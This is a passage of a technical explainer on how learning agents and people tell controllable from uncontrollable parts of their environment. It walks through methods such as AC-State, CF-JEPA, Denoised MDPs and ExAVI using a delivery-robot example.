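Suppose the driver always takes the bridge when it is down and the tunnel when it is up. Two rows of the table are then empty, so nobody can compare the choices from the same starting position. The formula still gives zero, because the starting position already determines the action, and it would do so even if choosing the tunnel made the bridge rise.

An operator who always called the keeper when the bridge was up would create a similar problem. The log would show raised bridges coming down 70% of the time, and the robot could conclude that they do so without a call. If the robot then didn't call the keeper, they would come down only 40% of the time.

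If nobody has ever called, the transition probabilities for calling can't be estimated by counting, because the calculation divides zero by zero. A test restricted to the actions in the log will also classify the bridge as uncontrollable. More data without any calls won't fix either problem.

The robot has to try calling, and a smaller effect takes more tries to detect. When the bridge is up, a call raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7, and about 20 tries with a call and 20 without are enough for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If a call raised the chance only to 0.41, the robot would need about 19,000 of each.

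Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* that certifying a variable as uncontrollable can take an impractical amount of data for this reason. An action may also have a large effect in only one state, which the agent can reach only by planning. If the radio worked only within sight of the bridge, a robot that tested it at the depot would not discover its effect. So an agent can't finish testing for control before it explores, but it needs to know what it controls to explore efficiently.

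The agent's own behaviour can also distort the test's results. If the robot chose its route based on the advertisement on the screen, its position would correlate with the screen, although neither affects the other.

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, ExoRL, builds up a set of variables that it can show to be controllable, without having to prove that any others are uncontrollable. It chooses its exploratory actions using only the variables in this set, and stops adding to the set when those variables are enough to reach each controllable state about as often as possible. The number of trials it needs grows with the number of controllable states, but only logarithmically with the total number of variables. Twenty two-valued variables have over a million possible states, but if only two of the variables are controllable, there are only four controllable states.

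The guarantee holds only if the variables divide as in the exogenous block MDP, which puts the drawbridge in c, and the reward does not depend on u. The algorithm must also be given a minimum probability with which a suitable policy can reach each controllable state, excluding unreachable ones. The controllable part can change at random, as the drawbridge does, unlike in the deterministic setting of Lamb and colleagues.

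### Actors and spectators

People also have to work out whether their actions matter. Ligneul and colleagues asked volunteers to explore a world with three states (a square, a circle and a triangle) and three actions. Under two of the four hidden rules, the action determined the next shape, and under the other two, the current shape did. The rules were noisy and changed without warning. After every six or seven moves, participants predicted what would follow each of two actions from the same shape. If their two predictions differed, they presumably believed that their actions mattered.

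Ligneul and colleagues proposed that people compare two predictors. The *actor* predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and the *spectator* predicts it from the present state alone. After each move, a running score Ω changes like this:

Ω ← Ω + α × (actor's probability − spectator's probability − Ω)

Both probabilities are the ones the predictors had assigned to the shape that appeared, and α sets the speed of learning. For example, if Ω is 0.1, α is 0.2, and the actor assigned the shape a probability of 0.8 while the spectator assigned it 0.4, Ω rises to 0.16. The further Ω is above a person's threshold, the more their predictions rely on the actor.

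This is an approximate, running version of the test used on the robot's log. Ligneul and colleagues base it on *transfer entropy*, which in this task is the conditional mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state.

Among 50 participants, the model with both predictors correctly predicted 72.1% of the time whether people would treat the world as controllable, compared with 66.5% for a model with only the actor predictor. The advantage was modest, but statistical comparisons across all three of the paper's experiments also favoured the combined model. In brain scans of 32 people, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the striatum tracked the difference between the two predictors' errors.

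The task also shows why control is hard to discover without exploring. Under one controllable rule, an agent can keep the world in its favourite state by repeating the same action. The next state is then certain whether or not the action is known, so the transfer entropy is zero, and the agent may have no evidence of its control even while using it perfectly.

In *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022) found that people become better at assessing control between childhood and adulthood, partly because they choose more informative actions. People may also have to infer who has control. In *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, 103 participants played in pairs, with only one player controlling the outcome at a time. Control switched between the players every 20 to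 30 trials without announcement, so they had to work out who had it from both players' actions and the results.

### Learned helplessness

After stress they could not control, animals and people often stay passive even when they could change their situation. Psychologists call this *learned helplessness*. Ligneul and colleagues studied it by giving 54 people mild electric shocks before the task with the shapes. Half could learn which key prevented a shock. Each of the others received the same sequence of shocks as a partner in the first group, whatever they pressed.

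The later task had no shocks, but people from the uncontrollable group needed more evidence before they inferred control, and they relied more on the spectator. They also gave identical predictions for both actions more often, although this was only just significant on a one-tailed test. Their overall accuracy was 61%, compared with 65% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that the shocks had lowered their general expectation of control without making them noticeably worse at the task.

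People can also feel in control when they aren't. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, participants who received no aversive stimulation had no way to work out the correct response, yet they reported the most control, more than participants who could stop the stimulation. *Sense of control buffers against stress* criticises earlier tasks, including that of Ligneul and colleagues, for making control either fully present or fully absent. It used a task designed to produce different degrees of felt control, and found that sense of control was consistently associated with stress in samples of 473 and 295 adults.

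In *A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control* (2009), Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan describe helplessness as a prior belief about how much influence actions have. Such a belief can result from sound reasoning about past environments and still be wrong about the present one.

The robot could end up in the same position. Suppose it is waiting at a raised bridge, with just enough time for the bridge to come down before it must cross. If the radio works, a call increases the robot's chance of delivering the parcel by 0.3. If making a call is as undesirable as lowering that chance by 0.03, calling is worthwhile for this trip only when the robot gives the radio more than a 10% chance of working. A robot that has had several broken radios might put the chance at 5%. It would then never call, so its log would never contain evidence that could change its estimate. To avoid this, it would have to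 consider the value of what a call might teach it for later trips, or sometimes call at random.

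## Learning the division from camera images

The tests for control described so far need named columns, but a camera supplies only pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel image contains 150,528 colour values, none of which is the position of the bridge. The robot can't count transitions between images either, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

The usual solution is an *encoder*, a neural network f that turns each image x into a much shorter latent state f(x). The world model then predicts latent states instead of images. What a latent state contains depends on how the encoder learns. An *autoencoder* learns by compressing an image and rebuilding it, with a penalty for every wrong pixel. On the riverbank, the screen may change more pixels than anything else, so an autoencoder would use much of its latent state to describe advertisements.

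Lamb and colleagues compare the problem to a video game. The 2019 remake of *Link's Awakening* plays much like the 1993 original, but it takes up 5.8 GB instead of 8 MB. The remake mostly adds graphics, and a planner needs only the rules of the game.

### Inverse models

An *inverse model* infers which action the agent took from the images before and after it. If the robot is at the depot in one image and at the bridge in the next, it must have gone to the bridge. The screen may also have changed from shoes to watches, but it would have done so whatever the robot did, so the change doesn't help identify the action. An encoder trained only to support this inference therefore does no better by representing the screen.

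Representing the drawbridge does help it infer the robot's action. Suppose the robot is at the bridge, chooses at random between waiting and trying to cross, and is still there in the next image. If the bridge was down, the robot must have waited, because an attempt to cross would have succeeded. If the bridge was up, the robot could have done either. If the bridge is down two thirds of the time, knowing its position reduces the average uncertainty about the action from 0.81 bits to 0.5 bits. This fits the exogenous block MDP, which puts the drawbridge in c.

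The method depends on the logged actions being unrelated to what the screen shows. If a driver tried to cross whenever the screen showed a shoe advertisement and waited otherwise, the advertisement would indicate the action at a raised bridge, and the encoder would learn to represent the advertisement.

### Looking several steps ahead

Guessing the action from consecutive images isn't always enough to learn to tell states apart. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a ring of six states, where one action moves the agent forward and the other moves it back. Suppose an encoder gives opposite states the same latent state, merging 1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6. The inverse model still guesses every action correctly, because a forward move always leads from 1/4 to 2/5, from 2/5 to 3/6, and from 3/6 back to 1/4. But a robot with this encoder can't tell its goal state from the one opposite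 it on the ring.

A longer gap between the images can reveal the difference. Suppose the robot can also stay put. If it starts at stop 1 and is at stop 3 two steps later, it must have moved forward both times. If it is at stop 6, it must have moved back once and stayed put once. So telling stop 3 from stop 6 helps in guessing its first action.

Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, uses gaps of different lengths. It takes an image x at time t and another k steps later, and guesses the action the agent took at time t:

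loss = −log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

The method averages this over the log and over values of k from 1 to a maximum K. The model predicts only the first action, and often can't do so with certainty, but its probabilities still carry information about where the agent was and where it ended up.

An encoder that copied the whole image would also minimise the loss, so AC-State looks for the encoder with the fewest latent states among those with the lowest loss. In practice, it adds noise to limit how much information gets through, then replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a list of codes.

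Longer gaps between images also help with the drawbridge. When the robot sets off from the depot, the next image shows where it went, so the bridge's position doesn't help in guessing its action. But suppose the robot chooses at random between waiting and going to the bridge, and, once there, between waiting and crossing. If it is at the bridge after two steps, the probability that it set off immediately is 0.55 if the bridge was down at the start and 0.62 if it was up, because a raised bridge is more likely to have kept it there. Training on two-step guesses therefore encourages the encoder to represent the bridge's position while the robot is still at the depot, which is when a planner needs that information.

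### What the guarantee requires

Lamb and colleagues aim to prove that, with unlimited data, the smallest encoder that achieves the lowest loss recovers exactly c, as the exogenous block MDP defines it. They have to show that the encoder can leave out u but must keep all of c.

Leaving out u costs nothing because u doesn't affect the best possible guess. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an action given the two images is proportional to the probability that the policy chose it, multiplied by the probability that it led to the later image x′. The second of these factors like this:

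P(x′ | x, a, k) = P(x′ | c′, u′) × P(c′ | c, a, k) × P(u′ | u, k)

Only the middle factor contains the action, so the others cancel when the action probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The policy that collected the data must also not depend on u, or the result would depend on u through the policy's probabilities.

To show that the encoder must keep all of c, Lamb and colleagues look for a *witness* for each pair of controllable states. A witness is a starting state from which the agent can reach either state in the same number of steps, but only by taking different first actions. Guessing the first action then requires telling the two states apart.

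The proof assumes that c has finitely many states and changes deterministically, that the log covers every action in every controllable state, and that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps. The river example violates two of these assumptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The drawbridge moves randomly, and the robot can't turn back in the tunnel.

AC-State worked well on a real robot arm with nine positions. Lamb and colleagues recorded 14,000 random moves over six hours, with a television, flashing lights, drinking-bird toys and people in the background. They trained a separate network to read the arm's position from each method's latent state. It was right 99.83% of the time with AC-State, 86.75% with a one-step inverse model and 20.82% with an autoencoder. The one-step model had merged the three positions in the middle row, an error the theory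 predicts.

In a simulation, the agent explored a maze while eight other agents moved at random in mazes of their own. Some of its actions sent it back to the start, so random movement rarely got far. AC-State planned routes to latent states it had seldom visited and reached all 68 positions within 25,000 samples, while the other methods reached between 20 and 25 positions. It used nearly 80 latent states to represent the 68 positions, so the practical version didn't quite find the smallest encoder.

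### Where the multi-step method fails

Some pairs of states have no witness. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, give an example with five controllable states. The agent chooses between two loops at a junction J, and elsewhere its action makes no difference:

| State | Next state after "left" | Next state after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| J | L1 | R1 |
| L1 | L2 | L2 |
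| L2 | J | J |
| R1 | R2 | R2 |
| R2 | J | J |

One step after leaving J, the agent is at L1 or R1, and after two steps it is at L2 or R2. The inverse model is given k, so it can predict the action taken at J from which loop the agent is on, without needing its position on that loop. After three steps the agent is back at J, and its position no longer depends on that action. AC-State's smallest encoder therefore has only three latent states: the junction, the left loop and the right loop.

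That is too few for planning. From "left loop", the next state is sometimes J and sometimes still "left loop", so the agent can't predict when it will next have a choice. If it starts at J and chooses left, right, right, right, it ends up at R1, but a model with merged states can't rule out J or the left loop.

The difficulty arises because the agent can return to J only after a multiple of three steps. It therefore can't reach both L1 and L2 in the same number of steps from any starting state, and increasing K doesn't change this.

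In other cases the only problem is that K is too small. Suppose the right loop has a single stop, R. With K = 3, the encoder can merge L2 and R, even though Lamb and colleagues' analysis implies that K = 3 is enough, since the agent can get from any state to any other in at most three steps. From J, the agent can be at L1 or R after one step, L2 or J after two, and J, L1 or R after three, so L2 and R are never alternatives. They become alternatives at four steps, when the agent is at R only if it first went left, and at L2 only if it first went right. Levine and colleagues prove that K = 2D² + D is always enough to separate two states that have a witness. For D = 3 that is 21, far more than this example needs.

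Their repaired method, ACDF, uses the larger K and adds a *forward loss*, which penalises the encoder when the next latent state is hard to predict:

forward loss = −log P(f(xₜ₊₁) | f(xₜ), aₜ)

With the merged states, "left loop" leads to J half the time, so each prediction from there has a loss of one bit. Separating L1 from L2 makes the next state certain and reduces this loss to zero. Levine and colleagues prove that an encoder minimising both losses is correct even when the timing is regular, although they still assume that c is deterministic.

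If the agent on the ring of six states can't stay put, every move takes it from an odd-numbered stop to an even-numbered one or back, whichever way it goes. Since the agent's choice of move doesn't affect this alternation, the definition allows whether the stop is odd or even to go into u. Then c only needs to record which of the three pairs of opposite stops the agent is in, and ACDF would also merge the two stops in each pair. An agent with the goal of reaching stop 1 and not stop 4 would still need to keep the odd-or-even information.

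In simulated mazes, both methods learned a usable encoder in all 20 training runs when the timing was irregular. In a maze with regular timing, ACDF succeeded in 19 of 20 runs and AC-State in one. Levine and colleagues describe AC-State's failures as in some sense "edge cases", because they shouldn't occur if the agent can stay put in even one controllable state. The delivery robot can wait, so this problem probably wouldn't affect it.

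### Latent collapse

A forward loss alone can't ensure that an encoder learns useful latent states. If the encoder gave every image the same latent state, the next one would be perfectly predictable but useless. Researchers call this *latent collapse*. It is a particular danger for *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the next latent state without having to reconstruct the image.

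*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced LeWM, which uses a loss term called SIGReg to prevent collapse, where every image gets the same latent state. SIGReg pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, and checks the fit along randomly chosen directions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) presents SMWM, which replaces SIGReg with an inverse model that infers actions from latent states. Training the inverse model discourages collapse because it couldn't tell one action from another if all images had the same latent state.

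Neither system separates the controllable part from the uncontrollable part. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, do this by splitting the latent state into z_c, with 128 numbers, and z_u, with 64. Four losses shape the two halves:

- The forward loss is the squared error in predicting the next latent state. One network predicts the next z_c from the present z_c and the action. Another predicts the next z_u from the present z_u alone.
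- The inverse loss is the squared error in guessing the action from z_c before and after it. It makes z_c carry information about what the agent did.
- The adversarial loss involves a network that tries to guess the action from z_u before and after it. Training improves this network's guesses but changes the encoder in the opposite direction, to make guessing harder. This removes information about the action from z_u.
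- SIGReg spreads out the latent states, as in LeWM.

The full objective is

total loss = forward + α × inverse + β × adversarial + γ × SIGReg

with β = 1, γ = 0.09 and α set to 3 or 10 depending on the task. To plan, the system imagines the results of sampled action sequences and compares them with an image of the goal, using only z_c. On the riverbank, the robot's position should end up in z_c and the screen in z_u, where a change of advertisement can't affect the comparison.

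The idea of learning two parts is older than CF-JEPA. Sawada (2018), in *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, trained one network for the object the agent controlled and another for moving obstacles, and added their outputs to rebuild the image. Without pretraining, the networks mixed up the controlled object and the obstacles. Denoised MDPs also divide the latent state, but like Sawada's method they have to rebuild the whole image, including distractors, which CF-JEPA does not.

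### How CF-JEPA performs

Byrd and colleagues tested the three systems on four simulated tasks: reaching with a thin two-part arm (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube) and moving between two rooms (TwoRoom). The distractors were coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. Each system trained on images with the same number of distractors as in its test. These are the success rates:

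| Task | Distractors | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Reacher | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT | 0 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| PushT | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| PushT | 64 | not tested | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Cube | 0 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Cube | 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Cube | 128 | not tested | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| TwoRoom | 0 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
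| TwoRoom | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom | 32 | not tested | 0.46 | 0.82 |

With two distractors, CF-JEPA does far better than LeWM on every task, but clearly beats SMWM only on Reacher. An inverse model without the split therefore already provides much of the protection against distractors. The split matters more when there are many distractors. SMWM's average of 0.27 on PushT has a standard deviation of 0.25, because it collapsed in some training runs and got worse without collapsing in others.

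The Cube results show little about perception because the commands in that task set the position of the robot's hand directly, so the planner hardly needs to see the arm. The success rate didn't change even when Byrd and colleagues hid the whole scene during control. They therefore added a reaching task in which the commands move the joints, so the system has to work out the arm's position from the image. With 16 distractors, CF-JEPA got within 6 cm of the goal in 83% of trials and SMWM in 79%. CF-JEPA got within 2 cm in 35% of trials and SMWM in 22%.

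To measure collapse, Byrd and colleagues used the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions the latent states spread out in:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

Here each λ is the variance along one of d perpendicular directions. If the variance is the same in ten directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 10. If all the variance is in one direction, the ratio is 1, the lowest possible value. On Reacher, adding two distractors reduced the ratio from 48.2 to 2.24 for LeWM, from 3.71 to 1.00 for SMWM and from 42.3 to 12.9 for CF-JEPA.

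A high ratio doesn't show that the latent state contains anything useful, since the state could be spreading out to represent rectangles. SMWM also solved Reacher two thirds of the time on clean images, even though its ratio was only 3.71. Byrd and colleagues got more direct evidence by training networks to redraw the image from each latent state. The arm was clear in the images drawn from z_c, blurred in those from z_u, and missing in those from LeWM and SMWM.

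On clean images, CF-JEPA trails LeWM by 0.25 on Reacher and 0.18 on PushT. Byrd and colleagues suggest that the inverse loss is responsible, because it makes the latent state encode the agent's movements as well as predict the future. SMWM, which also has an inverse loss, trails LeWM on the same two tasks. But CF-JEPA and SMWM both beat LeWM on clean Cube and TwoRoom, so an inverse loss doesn't always hurt. The clean scores for LeWM and SMWM come from their original papers, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

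Byrd and colleagues offer another explanation for why CF-JEPA did better on PushT with two distractors than with none. SIGReg forces z_u to carry information, but a clean PushT image contains nothing uncontrollable, so some information about the block may end up in z_u, which the planner ignores. In support of this, they could read the block's position and angle more accurately from z_c after training with distractors. The model trained with distractors also scored 0.87 on clean images, compared with 0.78 for the model trained on clean images, halving the gap to LeWM.

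Like the exogenous block MDP, CF-JEPA also assumes that the two parts never interact, so the drawbridge would have to be represented in z_c. The inverse loss somewhat favors encoding it there, but Byrd and colleagues have not proved that the encoder will do so. They say the model would need to be extended to handle a person working beside a robot, and they have tested it only in simulation with one kind of distractor.

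### Videos without recorded actions

The methods above all require a record of the agent's actions, which hardly any of the vast number of internet videos of people and robots include. A *latent action model* is meant to infer the missing actions. One network takes two consecutive frames and produces a short code, the *latent action*. Another uses the earlier frame and the code to predict the later frame. Researchers hope that, because the code is short, it will describe what the agent did, so that they can use it as a substitute label when training robots.

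Moving backgrounds undermine this. Information about the screen doesn't help the model predict a recorded action, but it helps a lot in predicting the whole next frame, because that frame includes the next advertisement and only the latent action can carry information about it.

Suppose the latent action is a single number, the robot's movement contributes a variance of 1 to the change between frames, and the screen independently contributes 9. Encoding the robot's movement leaves an error of 9, but encoding the screen's changes leaves an error of 1, so training will favour the screen.

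In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for linear models. If the background varies in every direction of the observation space, no latent action that minimises the prediction error can be independent of the next background, because for any latent action that ignores the next background, there is another that uses it and predicts the next frame better.

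They tested a nonlinear model called LAPA on pairs of robot recordings with the same movements but different robot bodies. The robot's appearance serves as the background here, because the action doesn't change it. They computed a latent action from an original frame and the altered version of the next frame, then had the model use it to predict what followed the original frame. The prediction looked like the altered frame, which showed that the latent action had encoded the robot's appearance along with its movement. The prediction's match to the true next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than that of ordinary predictions, or roughly five times the squared error. Its match to the altered frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than when the model saw altered frames throughout.

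Lee and colleagues analyse three remedies that earlier researchers had proposed:

- Use an encoder that responds little to the background. The disturbance equals how often the background changes multiplied by how much the encoder's output changes when it does, and the designer can reduce the latter.
- Compute the latent action in one setting and use it to predict the next frame in another. A code for the first setting's background is no help with the second, so the model has to encode what the two share. This requires recordings of the same movement in both settings.
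- Train the latent action to predict something the background barely affects. This could be a small number of recorded actions, or *optical flow*, an estimate of how each part of the image is moving.

All three helped in experiments with nonlinear models. In a simulated running task with drifting colours and camera angles, a policy based on ordinary latent actions had a normalised return of 0.05. A more robust encoder raised this to 0.15, prediction across settings to 0.16, recorded actions to 0.15 and optical flow to 0.18. All of these returns are still low.

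The remedies also reduced copying on Bridge V2, a collection of real robot recordings. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with altered frames, the ordinary model's prediction was 0.69 decibels closer to the altered frame than to the true one. With each of the three remedies they tried, the prediction was between 3.2 and 4.0 decibels closer to the true frame. Recorded actions did best, and reduced the normalised error in recovering the robot's movements from 0.419 to 0.120.

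Optical flow would be less reliable on the river, because a passing boat also produces flow. The model cannot determine from video alone whether to describe the boat's movement or the robot's, but even a few recorded actions would help it distinguish the two.

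## Deciding which uncontrollable things to keep predicting

An agent that has identified the uncontrollable part of its world still has to decide how much of it to keep track of. CF-JEPA plans using only the controllable half of its latent state. A robot that planned this way would lose parcels if the drawbridge had ended up in the uncontrollable half, because its plans would ignore the bridge.

Suppose the robot sets off for a lowered bridge. The bridge is still down when it arrives with probability 0.8. If the bridge has gone up, the robot can wait one step, and the bridge comes down in that time with probability 0.4. The bridge route therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. If the bridge starts up, the same sum gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The bridge starts down two times in three, so the robot's policies compare like this:

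| Policy | Success if the bridge starts down | Success if it starts up | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Always take the tunnel | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bridge if down, tunnel if up | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Looking at the bridge before choosing saves about 37 parcels in every thousand compared with always taking the bridge, while looking at the screen saves none. Looking at the bridge helps even though the robot has no more control over it than before.

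### Relevance to the reward

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. In the paper's example, a person opens the curtains to let in as much sunlight as possible. Opening them startles a bird outside, while a plane crosses the sky.

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Curtain; the robot's position | Bird; the robot's tyre tracks |
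| Uncontrollable | Weather; drawbridge | Plane; screen |

Wang and colleagues define useful information as information that is both controllable and relevant to the reward. This definition excludes the weather, which works in the curtain example because opening the curtains is the best plan whatever the weather. But it also excludes the drawbridge, which is relevant to the reward but uncontrollable, even though the robot's best route depends on it.

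The paper allows for such cases, noting that a sailor shouldn't ignore the wind, and its formal definition is stricter than the table suggests. It divides the state into a part x, which the planner keeps, and two parts it can discard, y and z:

- The next x depends only on the present x and the action.
- The next y depends only on the present y.
- The next z may depend on everything, but z affects neither the reward nor the other parts.
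- The reward is the sum of a term for x and a term for y.

The drawbridge affects the robot's next position, so it has to be in x, just as it has to be in c in the exogenous block MDP. The screen can go in y, even if it earns advertising income, because that income is added to the delivery reward. Traffic lights can't go in y when the agent is driving, because the penalty for running a red light depends on the light and the car together and so isn't a sum of separate terms.

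Putting everything in x would also satisfy these conditions, so Wang and colleagues train the model to keep x small:

loss = reconstruction error + (1 + k) × KL(x) + KL(y) + KL(z)

Each KL term measures how much the encoder's description of that part, made after seeing the image, differs from the model's prediction. With k above zero, describing an unpredictable advertisement in x adds a larger penalty than describing it in y. Moving the drawbridge to y would also reduce the penalty, but x alone would then no longer predict whether the robot gets across.

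The division can still keep more than the robot needs for planning. Suppose the boat timetable determined both when the bridge moved and which advertisements the screen showed, and the screen earned income. The timetable would have to be in x because it affects the bridge. The screen couldn't be in y because it depends on the timetable, and it couldn't be in z because it affects the reward. It would have to be in x too, although the robot needs only the timetable and the bridge to choose a route. Wang and colleagues leave finer divisions to future work.

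They report better results than earlier methods on simulated movement and desk tasks with several kinds of distractor. Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes the method's performance with distractors as moderate and more variable. Pan and colleagues compared the method with DreamerV2, which has an undivided latent state, in their 2023 tests of Iso-Dream++. The method scored below DreamerV2 on all four movement tasks with video backgrounds, including 214 against 655 on the walking task. These groups were testing a rival's method and may not have found its best settings, but their results make it hard to rely on the method to find the right x.

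### Dropping a reward without dropping the state

The theorem of Dietterich and colleagues allows the agent to drop an uncontrollable term from the reward, but not to drop u from the state, and its proof shows why.

Write the reward as r_u(u) + r_c(c, u, a), and let V(c, u; h) be the largest expected total reward the agent can get with h steps left. The theorem splits it into two terms:

V(c, u; h) = V_u(u; h) + V_c(c, u; h)

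The proof is by induction on h. With one step left, the action affects only r_c, so V_u is r_u and V_c is the largest available r_c. Now suppose the split holds with h − 1 steps left. With h steps left, the value of taking action a is

r_u(u) + r_c(c, u, a) + γE[V_u(u′; h − 1)] + γE[V_c(c′, u′; h − 1)]

where γ is the discount factor and E is the expected value. The first and third terms are the same for every action, because the action has no effect on u′. They can't change which action is best, so together they form V_u(u; h), and the maximum of the other two terms over the actions is V_c(c, u; h). A policy that maximises the controllable rewards alone therefore maximises the total.

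V_c still depends on u. At the start of a trip, V_c is 0.88 if the bridge is down and 0.75 if the bridge is up, and the best action is different in each case. An agent that deleted u from the state as well as from the reward would have to take the same route in both cases, and could achieve a value of at most 0.80.

Suppose a delivered parcel is worth 1, and the robot's owner also runs the port and collects a toll of k from a boat whenever the bridge is up at step 1. The robot can subtract the toll from the reward, but it still needs to look at the bridge, because the toll depends on whether the bridge is up.

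As with the advertising income, subtracting the toll saves trips only if the toll's variance is greater than −2 times its covariance with delivery. If the agent always takes the bridge, the toll has a variance of 0.222k² and a covariance with delivery of −0.133k. The covariance is negative because a raised bridge brings in the toll but makes a late parcel more likely. Subtracting the toll therefore helps only if k is more than 1.2. With a toll of 2, the total has a variance of 0.516, compared with 0.16 for delivery alone, so the bound on the number of trips is 3.2 times as large. With a toll of 1, the two rewards partly cancel and the total has a variance of only 0.116.

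Dietterich and colleagues give formulas for computing both quantities one step at a time, so a designer with a model can check the condition from any starting state.

### Learning by watching

The division also affects how an agent should gather data. The robot has to enter the tunnel to learn what happens when it does, but it can learn how the bridge moves just by watching.

Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, use this to improve guarantees on *regret*, the total expected reward an agent loses over all its trips by not following the best policy. They compare their algorithm, ExAVI, with UCBVI, a standard algorithm that doesn't use the division. UCBVI adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, so the agent explores them.

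ExAVI has no exploration bonus, because the robot learns just as much about the bridge's movements whatever it does. After each trip, ExAVI updates its counts of how u changed and uses them to estimate P(u′ | u). It multiplies this estimate by the known P(c′ | c, u, a) to get a complete world model. It then plans with that model and takes the action that looks best.

Let S_c and S_u be the numbers of controllable and uncontrollable states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a trip and K the number of trips. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper bounds on regret are the sums of these terms:

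| Algorithm | Term that grows with the number of trips | Term that does not |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | H²√(S_u S_c A K) | H³(S_u S_c)²A |
| ExAVI | H²√(S_u K) | H³S_u² |

The growing term is smaller than UCBVI's by a factor of √(S_c A). With 100 controllable states and 5 actions, this is √500, or about 22. Judging by these terms alone, UCBVI would need 500 times as many trips to guarantee the same average regret per trip. Maran and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can fundamentally improve on this dependence on S_u.

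Part of ExAVI's 22-fold improvement over UCBVI comes from knowing the controllable dynamics from the start, which UCBVI has to learn. But that knowledge would be much less useful if the agent didn't separate what it can affect from what it can't, because it wouldn't know which of its remaining uncertainties it could resolve by watching.

The same knowledge speeds up model-free learning. Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of one action in one state after each step. Maran and colleagues' version, ExAQ, uses one observed change in u to update the value of every combination of controllable state and action, or 500 values in this example.

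In some problems, an agent can realistically know the controllable dynamics. An investor can't predict a share price but knows exactly how a purchase changes their cash and holdings. A reservoir operator can't control the rain but can calculate the next water level by adding the inflow and subtracting the water released. Even for the reservoir, the division between what the operator can and can't affect is approximate, because evaporation depends on the water's surface area. The net inflow is independent of the operator's decisions only if the walls are nearly vertical or evaporation is small.

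### When watching isn't enough

In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for agents that always take the action that looks best on current evidence. They assume that all the randomness comes from u, and that the agent knows the reward function and the rule that gives the next c from the current c, the action and the next u.

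With those assumptions, the agent can work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. It can take the record of u from one trip, replay it with any other policy, calculate each c and add up the rewards. Every trip therefore provides evidence about every policy, including ones the agent has never tried.

The paper's bound on regret is H²S_u√K, which also doesn't depend on the number of controllable states or actions. Maran and colleagues' leading term is smaller by a factor of √S_u. However, Liang and colleagues extend their method to continuous controllable states, such as the amount of energy in a battery, using linear approximations of the value. In their small simulated problems, always taking the action that looked best led to less regret than adding a bonus for exploration.

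They also prove that this can fail badly if the agent doesn't know the reward function or the controllable dynamics. For any algorithm that never explores, there is a problem where its regret grows in proportion to the number of trips, so it never learns to do better.

This can happen with the tunnel. Suppose the tunnel is clear with probability 0.75, but the robot doesn't know this and finds it blocked on its first attempt. The robot estimates success rates by counting, so its estimate for the tunnel is zero. The bridge route then looks better even when the bridge is up, so the robot never enters the tunnel again and never corrects its estimate. It loses about 37 parcels in every thousand, even though it learns the bridge's movements perfectly. A robot that never tries its radio has the same problem.

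The agent must also be able to see u no matter what it does. If the robot couldn't see the bridge from the tunnel, it would learn less about the bridge on trips through the tunnel, so its choice of route would affect how quickly it learned.

Liang and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Dietterich and colleagues and of Efroni and colleagues, for filtering out the uncontrollable part and so producing worse policies. The objection holds for an agent that leaves the drawbridge out of its model. It doesn't apply to the theorem above, which removes only a term of the reward and keeps u in the state. Efroni and colleagues do let the agent ignore u, but they assume that u affects neither c nor the reward, in which case ignoring it doesn't make the policy worse. The disagreement is about which of these assumptions fit practical problems, and in warehouses and power grids the uncontrollable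 part usually matters a great deal.

### Stock and demand

Inventory management is a practical example. A shop decides how much to order without controlling how much its customers want. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, a paper from Amazon, treat demand as the uncontrollable part and the stock level as the controllable part. In the simplest case, where deliveries arrive immediately and customers who find nothing left don't come back for it, the stock changes like this:

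next stock = max(stock + order − demand, 0)

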